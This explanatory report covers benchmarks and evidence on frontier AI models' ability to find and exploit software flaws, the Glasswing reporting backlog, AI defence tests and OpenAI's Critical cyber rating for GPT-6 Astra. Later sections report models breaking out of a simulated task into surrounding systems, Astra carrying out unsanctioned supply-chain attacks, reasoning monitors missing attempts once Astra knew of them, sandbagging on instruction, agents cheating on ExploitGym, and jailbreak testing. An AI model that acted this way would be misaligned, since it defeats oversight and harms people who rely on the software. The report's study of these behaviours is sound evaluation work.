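Finding a flaw means identifying a mistake that could compromise security. Researchers often confirm it with a proof of concept, which triggers the mistake and may, for example, crash the program. An exploit does much more, and might give an attacker control of the machine. Fixing the flaw requires a patch that doesn't break anything else, and users have to install it.

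Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to exploit software flaws, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). When Anthropic announced the model, no public benchmark was hard enough to measure this skill, but two appeared within weeks.

ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It gives credit for 16 capabilities, from triggering a flaw to full code execution, which means running any code the attacker likes. Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 21 of the 41, and no other model did so under the same conditions. On ExploitGym, the set of 898 tasks that OpenAI's agents later tried to cheat on, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw 157 times and Opus 4.6 did so 15 times. ExploitGym's main test switched off some security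 defences, whereas ExploitBench left them on.

A benchmark that measured only whether a model could trigger the flaw would have made all these models look similar. Comparing two models on "hacking" therefore requires knowing which of these skills the test covered.

### Epoch AI's review

In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on the model. Its review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. The index estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. A simple average of the scores would not work, because developers run different models on different tests and some tests are much harder than others.

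Epoch AI also allowed for tasks that no model could solve. ExploitGym's developers thought only 60–70% of its flaws could be exploited in the way the test required, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. This raised Mythos Preview's result from 17% to 27%. The index was much the same with any ceiling of at least 50%.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If progress had stayed on trend, a model this capable would have arrived around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so we can't tell from the index alone how far apart the two models were.

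Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and a financial software benchmark that Anthropic had built. Anthropic ran its own model on all of these except the ranges, so those results call for some caution. The jump in exploitation still looks real, because ExploitBench's developers checked the records of the runs and AISI's independent results also showed a clear improvement.

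The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear, partly because no public benchmark of this skill was still hard enough to separate the best models. The closest substitute was a private Anthropic test in which models look for flaws and then try to exploit them. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash in 76.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%, a much smaller gap than on the exploitation benchmarks.

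Epoch AI therefore looked at how many flaws organisations had reported in their software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of high- or critical-severity flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

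Glasswing gave organisations both a better model and a large budget to search for flaws. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Separating the two effects would require running both models on the same code with the same budget, and Epoch AI had no such comparison.

There was some, though limited, evidence that earlier models were already good at finding flaws in software. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw that somebody else has already found is easier than finding it in a large program.

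Curl, a library for transferring data, was a harder test because it is heavily audited and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but only one was real, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found problems better than the earlier tools. The result is evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview finds a whole class of flaws that other tools miss. It doesn't show how well the model would do on neglected software, because the maintainers had already fixed most of curl's flaws.

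Epoch AI concluded that the gain in finding flaws was probably in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Skill at exploitation helps with both, because a working exploit is good evidence that a flaw is real. This improvement is useful if models can produce reports faster than people can check them.

### The argument from GPT-5.5

By June, sceptics were pointing out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that OpenAI had released it without a catastrophe. They argued that if the two models were equally capable, Anthropic had exaggerated the danger.

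Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were less evenly matched than the sceptics thought. Some of the scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, but Glasswing's partners received a stronger version. Other comparisons used benchmarks that were too easy to show a difference between the two models.

Still, GPT-5.5 was a capable model, so the lack of a catastrophe needs an explanation. Safeguards may have stopped many of the people who would have misused it. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with stronger security abilities, to authorised users, according to InternetUA's *Відповідь Mythos* (2026). But safeguards are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models as capable as Mythos Preview.

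A better explanation is that too little time had passed. The sceptics were already making their argument two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Criminals need time to learn a new tool and build it into their operations, and victims may not discover a break-in for months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a visible catastrophe in the first two months is 20% if the model is dangerous and 2% if it is harmless. Somebody who initially thought the two equally likely would still put the chance that the model was dangerous at about 45% after two months without a catastrophe.

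Patching could explain some of the calm, but figures from that spring suggest it mattered mainly for large companies' products. Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws, and a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, according to Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026).

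In October the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) offered another explanation in *AI #192*. He argued that authorised testers and well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important recent hacks, which is why those hacks had done no major damage. He called this "borrowed time".

Each of these explanations implies a different pattern of harm. If safeguards were holding attackers back, harm should rise once an open-weight model of similar ability appears. If attackers only needed time, harm should rise even without a new model. If patching was protecting people, harm should be concentrated in software that its owners are slow to update. The sceptics' case will be much stronger if none of this happens.

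Later releases don't provide a clean test, because developers and governments restricted those too. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked Anthropic to limit access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and then had OpenAI release GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners at first.

The lack of a catastrophe is also a poor test of how capable a model is. At most it shows that OpenAI could release a model like GPT-5.5 without immediate catastrophe, given the safeguards and defences of the time. That is a reason to question how much Anthropic's restriction achieved, but it doesn't undermine the exploitation results.

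### What happened to the flaws

Anthropic has scanned open-source projects itself and publishes the totals on a dashboard. It also keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. Openwall (2026), a security website, recorded some of the first figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
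| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting for a patch tripled.

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 flaws that the ledger marks as fixed. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the ledger listed another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. VulnCheck analyst Patrick Garrity called the result a "staggering failure".

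The figure of 217 fixed flaws understates the repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's figures, points out that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 patched flaws, of which 217 are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The counts probably differ because Anthropic withholds details until users have had time to install a patch. Between early September and early November, VulnCheck reported only 15 new fixes, while the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Neither the ledger nor the dashboard includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

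Even with the higher figure, repairs are far behind discoveries, and much of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws by November and confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 on to maintainers by this route. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, and others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the staff to report them. At least 18 of the flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

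Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports without outside checks. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings, so it let projects sign up to receive unchecked reports. This speeds up reporting but leaves the checking to maintainers. VulnCheck describes 34 later reports to curl. The maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

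That doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real, because the figure covers only the findings that outside firms checked, about 17% of the total. Anthropic sends the most serious-looking ones for checking first, so the rate may not apply to the rest. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that "true positives" include duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, so reporting a true positive doesn't always protect anyone.

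Repairs are especially hard to get done in open-source projects because many depend on volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that own their code can make repairs faster. Anthropic says its public model Claude Opus 4.7 helped to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of a scanning service for business customers.

### What the number of flaws leaves out

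Counting findings gives a minor bug the same weight as one that lets an attacker take over a bank's servers. Severity ratings should correct for this, but Claude's own ratings are too high. Garrity looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The outside firms also disagreed with Claude, though less sharply. They confirmed 62.4% of 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical as belonging at that level.

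Many real flaws are also no use to an attacker, because other defences block them or the faulty code never runs in practice. Repair time matters as well, since a flaw that stays open for a year gives attackers far longer to find it. A rough formula for the number of usable flaws that attackers find before a repair is

N × u × (1 − e^(−λT)),

where N is the number of flaws, u is the share that an attacker could use, λ is the rate at which attackers find each one and T is how long it stays open.

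As an invented example, suppose λ is 2% a month. One company has 1,000 flaws, of which 5% are usable, and fixes them all in two weeks. Another has 100 flaws, of which half are usable, and leaves them open for a year. Each has 50 usable flaws, but attackers would find about 0.5 of the first company's and 11 of the second's. The first company is much safer, even though it has ten times as many flaws. A fuller estimate would also weight each flaw by the damage it could do.

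Users remain exposed to a flaw until they install the patch. Releasing a patch can even help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw. Mythos Preview cut the time needed to turn a newly disclosed flaw into an exploit from weeks to hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). By November, attackers no longer needed a restricted model to do this. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built exploits for six versions of Firefox from patches that had not yet reached users, at about $1,000 each.

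VulnCheck tried to measure danger more directly. It found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as evidence against Anthropic's warnings. But the number would also be low if Anthropic's programme were succeeding, since the aim is to fix flaws before attackers learn of them. Attackers also exploit only a small share of all catalogued flaws. The figure leaves out flaws that Anthropic found but nobody has yet catalogued, which are the most likely to be unfixed.

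Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That figure is misleading because it leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch, and maintainers had by then patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Repair times by severity would be more informative.

This affects how long Anthropic should keep a flaw secret. The industry convention is to give maintainers 90 days before publishing the details. Anthropic plans to cut this to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter period makes sense if attackers with similar models will soon find the same flaws. But if overloaded maintainers can't patch a flaw in time, publication will give attackers the details while it is still open.

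## Tests of defensive skill

In Glasswing, models found flaws faster than people could fix them, which would be less worrying if models could also fix them. Several tests now measure defensive skills such as repairing software, detecting intruders and keeping them out. A high score on one of these tests doesn't show that risk has fallen, and a low score is weak evidence of how well the model attacks.

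### Three scores for the same flaws

*BountyBench* (2025) sets three tasks on the same 40 flaws, each of which had earned a reward of between $10 and $30,485. In the Detect task, an agent has to find a flaw without a description of it. In the Exploit task, it gets the full report of the flaw and has to attack it. In the Patch task, it has to repair a known flaw so that an existing exploit stops working and the program still passes its tests. Agents had up to three attempts at each task. These are the results for six of the ten agents:

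| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| OpenAI Codex with o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55% | 50% |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |

Agents were far better at repairing flaws than at finding them. With o3, OpenAI's programming agent Codex patched 36 of the 40 flaws but found only five. The 90% patch rate therefore applies to flaws that somebody has already found.

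The scaffold also made a large difference. o3 patched 90% of the flaws when it ran in Codex, but only 35% when it ran in the custom agent. Programming agents come with tools for editing code, which help with repairs but not necessarily with exploits. Codex with o3 also refused 14.1% of the time, which may have lowered its exploit score. The gap between its 90% patch score and its 47.5% exploit score is therefore weak evidence that o3 itself is better at defence than at attack.

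To show that it has detected a flaw, BountyBench requires an agent to submit a working exploit. That exploit would help a criminal as well as the software's owner, even though people often class detection as a defensive skill. Patching mostly helps defenders, because an attacker gains little from repairing someone else's program, but a published patch can reveal where the flaw was.

Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table. A model called Wonder had the top score, 80.36%, on 5 November 2026 in Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), a different test of finding and patching bugs. The score combines both tasks, so it doesn't show whether models are now good at finding bugs, patching them or both. Cheap models score nearly as high. MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.36% at $0.05 per test, compared with $3.66 for Wonder, so price is unlikely to stop a small organisation from using such a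 model.

### Defending and attacking at the same time

In real systems, a repair also has to leave the service running. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (*Cybersecurity AI*, 2025) tested this in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a hacking training platform. In each match, two teams had identical vulnerable machines, and each team used one AI agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4. Teams earned points for capturing flags and for keeping their services available during the 15-minute match.

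Twelve matches were draws, mostly because neither side captured a flag and both kept their services running. In 10 of the other 11, the two sides captured the same number of flags, usually none, and the team with less downtime won.

Of the 46 teams, 25 (54.3%) repaired at least one flaw and 13 (28.3%) broke into the opponent's machine. Only 11 teams (23.9%) made a repair and kept their services fully available, and only 7 (15.2%) did both without an intruder getting in. Defence therefore had a higher success rate than attack only if teams that lost some availability are counted. Defending agents often changed settings that had nothing to do with the flaw.

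Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between the break-in rate and either of the stricter defence rates, and called this near-parity. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. Under the strictest definition of defence, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 30 in the attackers' favour. The matches were also short, which gave attackers little time for multi-stage attacks.

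### Ranges with AI defenders

Researchers from the same group later added AI defenders to cyber ranges, supplying the active defenders that Zero Energy lacked. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, report that this reduced attackers' success to between 0 and 55%. The group's follow-up, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, misstates the result as a reduction by 0 to 55%. The difference matters, because a reduction to zero means that every attack failed and a reduction by zero means that the defender achieved nothing. Both happened in the original experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in all the runs in this table:

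| Network | Without a defender | With AI defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 with one machine defended, 0 with all defended |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 with one machine defended, 0 with all defended |
| Company network | 11 machines in about 4 hours | 6 in 12 hours against Opus 4.6, 11 in under 5 hours against a smaller model |
| Military exercise | 16 machines in about 48 hours over several sessions | 0 in 5 to 7 hours against either model |

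The 55% seems to come from the company network, where the attacker took over 6 machines instead of 11. The range of 0 to 55% leaves out the runs in which the defender made little or no difference.

Some of the zeros are also less impressive than they look. On the 30-machine network, the defenders kept the attacker out by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A company that did this would shut down its own services, and the same approach would have lost points in the Hack The Box matches.

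In the military exercise, the smaller model put its firewall rules on the wrong machine and never detected the attacker. Strong passwords and other existing protections kept the attacker out. The defended runs were also much shorter than the 48 hours the attacker had needed in total without a defender, although the attacker had compromised three machines in one undefended session of about four hours.

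On the company network, Opus 4.6 changed the passwords but did not secure the monitoring system, and the attacker found the new passwords in that system's records. The attacker still won but took three times as long, which would have given human staff more time to step in. The smaller model detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, but later locked itself out of its own machine.

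The follow-up repeated the last two exercises over 20 runs in total. The attackers won all ten runs on the company network, and all ten on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Balassone and colleagues concluded that the network's design alone determined the outcome. It did determine who won, but the choice of defender also affected how much damage the attackers did. On the company network, they took over an average of 4.6 machines against Opus 4.6 and 9.8 against the smaller model.

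These tests probably make the defenders look better than they would against a careful intruder. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told the attacking agents to be stealthy, but the agents still set off thousands of alerts.

### AISI's search of its own cloud systems

AISI spent two weeks searching its research platform for configuration mistakes. This was closer to ordinary defensive work, because the flaws were real and AISI could fix them. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* compares three methods.

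Having a model read the source code was the easiest method to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. However, many of those flaws were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit, and some were deliberate design choices. AISI needed its most experienced engineers to sort through the reports, so this method took the most staff time.

In the other two methods, an agent explored a test copy of the platform by itself, or a security researcher directed a model and approved each action. Both methods gave more reliable results and found the fault that let an intruder impersonate other users. Exploiting it took five linked steps, and AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150, and model time for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

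An intruder with an ordinary researcher's access could have used a similar model to look for the same fault. The search made AISI safer because its staff looked for the fault first and repaired it. They had less reason to be confident of catching an intruder in the act, since a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, though a more advanced one flagged some of it.

AISI did not have engineers carry out the same search without AI, so the exercise doesn't show how much the models added.

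### When defensive skill lowers risk

A model's defensive skill protects an organisation only if the organisation can use the model, trusts its output enough to act on it, and installs the fix before an attacker arrives. If these conditions are independent, the share of known flaws that AI repairs in time is roughly

p × a × t × d,

where p is the share of flaws the model can repair correctly, a is the share that belong to organisations with access to it, t is the share of its repairs that those organisations accept, and d is the share of accepted repairs that they install in time.

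Suppose, for example, that p is 90%, a is 50%, t is 60% and d is 50%. AI would then repair 13.5% of the flaws in time. A perfect model would raise that to 15%, while installing every accepted repair in time would raise it to 27%.

Each condition can fail in practice. Restrictions that keep a model from criminals also keep it from many small organisations. AISI's engineers had to check the models' reports before relying on them. Glasswing's backlog of fixes shows how long repairs can take even when the flaws are real. AISI did well on all three because it had access to the models, engineers who knew the code and the authority to change it. A hospital that runs old software from an outside supplier may have none of these.

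### Why weak defence doesn't mean weak attack

*Beyond Success Rate* tested models on hacking puzzles from Cybench and on 31 questions about simulated intrusions, which the models answered by searching security records. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the puzzles and earned 81.0% of the points on the questions, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% and earned 93.9%. Anyone who saw only the defensive scores would have thought GPT-5.5 was the less capable model, even though it was better at attacking.

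Defense and attack differ in what counts as failure. An agent that breaks a service while repairing it has failed as a defender, but an attacker may not mind breaking a victim's service. A defender who closes nine out of ten ways in may also still lose, because an attacker can succeed with the one that remains. In BountyBench, the custom agent with GPT-4.1 patched far fewer flaws than Codex with o3 but exploited slightly more.

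A model can also be good at defense without much offensive skill. The smaller model in the cyber ranges captured no flags when it attacked the 6-machine and 30-machine networks, but it protected them about as well as Opus 4.6 did.

Refusals can create a false impression of this pattern. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.4% on the investigations but zero on the puzzles because it refused all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol at first scored 91.4% on the investigations and 9.4% on the puzzles. In a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, it solved 87.2% of the puzzles, although other changes between the runs may have contributed to the increase.

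The defensive scores may also be too high, because the investigation questions have been public since 2017. Without the security records or any other tools, Opus 4.8 still earned 50% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 55%, possibly because the answers were in their training data. A high score on this test is therefore doubtful evidence that a model could investigate a new intrusion.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

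In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026) sets out Chismon's reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Attacks suit automation because a working exploit gives a clear signal of success, whereas defenders often can't tell whether an action has helped. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, but defenders work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption they want to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it, which slows defenders down.

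The tests give Chismon's argument considerable support. More than half of the teams that repaired a flaw on Hack The Box lost some availability, and AI defenders on the ranges cut off servers and locked themselves out.

Chismon's argument is weaker for software repairs. A developer can check that an exploit no longer works and that the program still passes its tests, as BountyBench does, although the tests may miss something. Organisations can also try changes on a copy first. His argument applies best to decisions made during an attack, when there is little time for such checks. He accepts that some uses are safe enough to start now, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts.

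The opposing argument is that defenders know their own systems and can act before an attack begins. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, suggests using AI to strengthen systems in advance and improve threat detection. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC is planning agents that find and fix weaknesses, possibly without human intervention.

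AISI's exercise is the best evidence for this view, because staff with access to the code found and closed a real route into their own systems before anyone was known to have used it. Martin reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026, and that attacks had not risen comparably by September. This may be because defenders are acting first, or because attackers have been slow to adopt the new models.

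The evidence from the ranges is more mixed. On the company and military networks, the defenders had maps, administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start. In one military run, Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. But across both studies, attackers won all 12 defended runs on the company network, so knowing the system and having a head start were not enough to protect a badly configured network. Defenders had both advantages in every defended run on these two networks, so the results don't show how much either helped. Repeating the runs without the head start, and scoring availability as well as intrusions, would test both sides of the argument.

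## GPT-6 Astra: from test results to a risk rating and a release

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI gave its new model GPT-6 Astra a cyber rating of "Critical", which none of its models had received before. It released the model two days later. The two decisions are compatible because the rating describes what the model can do without safeguards, while the release depended on how well OpenAI expected its safeguards to work.

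### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. Both concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real operations.

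A model can also reach Critical in two ways. It can develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI reasons that a High model makes existing dangers worse, whereas a Critical one could create an unprecedented danger. A High model therefore needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them throughout its development.

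OpenAI applied its High cybersecurity rating as a precaution before it was sure any model had reached that level. GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking puzzles in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High. It first treated a model as High in February 2026.

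This policy makes sense if missing safeguards would do far more damage than unnecessary ones. But it makes the label harder to interpret, because a model that OpenAI "treats as High" may have clearly passed the threshold, or OpenAI may have been unable to rule out that it had.

OpenAI was similarly cautious with Astra at first. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said only that the company could not rule out that Astra had met the Critical threshold, and OpenAI tightened security while testing continued. The September rating was the stronger claim that Astra had met it.

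### The evidence for the rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of 41 known browser flaws. Mythos Preview had achieved full code execution 21 times on the same test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's score may be inflated because its training data may have included information about old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

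OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 39.0% on this version. Some of the drop may come from the scoring. The original score combines progress across five attempts and gives credit for partial success, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of full code execution. During this test, Astra also found and used two zero-days that weren't among the 20 flaws and that it could not have remembered from published reports.

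Astra scored 42.4% on the updated ExploitGym, which has 869 tasks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The test's developers estimated that only 60–70% of the tasks in the earlier version were solvable. If the same is true of the updated version, Astra solved roughly two-thirds of the solvable tasks.

The definition of Critical concerns unknown flaws in real systems, so OpenAI's laboratory tests on widely used software are more relevant than either benchmark. The company's security experts gave Astra source code, research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, but didn't suggest where to look. Astra compromised a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra adapted its attack to that release in another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary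 user's account, it also took full control of an operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI has withheld the product names and technical details because the flaws may still be unpatched, so outsiders can't check how well protected the targets were.

Irregular provided outside evidence with its FrontierCyber test, which uses real software and devices with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the testers set the starting position and a goal, such as reading a protected file, and the model has to find its own route. Nobody knows the route in advance, so Irregular has to predict each task's difficulty from features such as the system's complexity and how closely people have already examined its code.

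| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 tasks) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 tasks | 15% (34 solved) | 38% (86 solved) |

The predictions of difficulty are rough. Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones. The results for each level are a poor guide to the limit of Astra's ability. The overall increase from 34 tasks to 86 is more reliable because both models were tested on the same tasks.

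The model's failure on all seven elite tasks is also weak evidence of a limit on its ability, since a model that could solve 35% of such tasks would still fail all seven about one time in twenty.

Irregular's ten longer scenarios test whether a model can carry out a whole operation and recover from mistakes. Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI describes the browser and operating system that Astra compromised as hardened, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular's result seems to count against the rating, because both routes to Critical require hardened targets. Astra may have succeeded in OpenAI's case because it had more time and helper agents, or the two organisations may define "hardened" differently. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an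 industry body for AI developers, notes that companies have little agreement on security best practice.

The first route also requires success against "many" critical systems. OpenAI's experts reported successes against one browser and one operating system, and Irregular reported zero-days in a widely used database and a mobile phone, among others. These targets are varied but few, so OpenAI had to extrapolate.

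The second route gained support in December, when AISI reported that Astra had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, with no planted route to follow. AISI took its results as support for the Critical rating. Confirmation from a government body was useful, but it came three months after the release. AISI also expects to test other developers' models, which would help show whether Astra is unusual.

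The evidence is good enough to justify the rating, especially if OpenAI would rather rate a model too high than too low. It does not show that Astra can break into most well-protected systems.

### Why OpenAI could release it

OpenAI tests capability with a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out the most that a skilled attacker could do with it. For the release decision, an internal group of OpenAI leaders considers the model together with its safeguards, and recommends release if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company's top leadership makes the final decision.

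OpenAI had to consider both criminals using Astra and the model taking harmful action without being asked. OpenAI's worst scenarios included an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial equipment, and a major intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and separate systems check conversations and can block an answer. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that show signs of misuse. It also limits the most sensitive work to vetted users through a programme called Daybreak.

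Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit with ordinary access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders. The model's underlying ability is the same in both cases, so its ExploitBench score greatly overstates the help an ordinary user would get. However, OpenAI ran this test to see whether safeguards obstructed legitimate work, so the 2.4% does not show how well those safeguards would resist someone determined to misuse the model.

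Even vetted defenders had to wait to use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a small group of testers would get this access first and Daybreak Blue would get it later. OpenAI released Astra to the public but withheld some of its uses, whereas Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public at all. OpenAI's approach lets far more people benefit from the model, but it depends much more on the safeguards working.

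Restrictions also hinder defensive security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models were frequently refusing many defenders' requests. Three days after its first warning about Astra, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Evidence that the safeguards work

OpenAI tested Astra's refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because the prompts came from AI attackers that OpenAI had told to defeat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise the test.

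This figure covers only the model's own refusals. If a second layer stopped nine in ten of the remaining 8.5%, less than 1% would get through both. This assumes the two layers fail independently, and the second layer adds much less if the same prompts tend to defeat both.

Testing the layers together is therefore important. OpenAI did this with automated searches for new jailbreaks, part of which used about 200,000 hours of processor time. Cyber jailbreaks that OpenAI already knew about produced no working exploits on ExploitBench, but the searches found new ones, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies, which had more information about the safeguards than an ordinary user would, also searched and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

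This is decent evidence that misuse would take skill and persistence. It can't rule out misuse, and OpenAI thinks some widely applicable jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. OpenAI aims to make these jailbreaks take a long time to find, and to catch people who use them.

The evidence on actions the models were not asked to take is more mixed. OpenAI gave its models ExploitGym's hardest tasks in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, where they could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But Astra's good behaviour evidently did not carry over to AISI's own simulations. AISI reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

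OpenAI also monitors Astra's actions and written reasoning for unauthorised behaviour, and can stop a task automatically. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out the break-in from the simulation, a monitor with access to both its actions and its reasoning caught every successful attempt. A monitor with access only to the reasoning missed many of them once Astra knew about the monitor. Because monitoring runs alongside the model's work, a harmful action can still happen before the monitor responds.

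Astra's control over its written reasoning could also affect future ratings. OpenAI told the model to underperform on two capability tests and hide this, and concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did so. This matters little for Astra, which already has the highest rating, but more for a later model that scores just below a threshold.

### The promise to halt

The 2025 framework's stricter rule for Critical models required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

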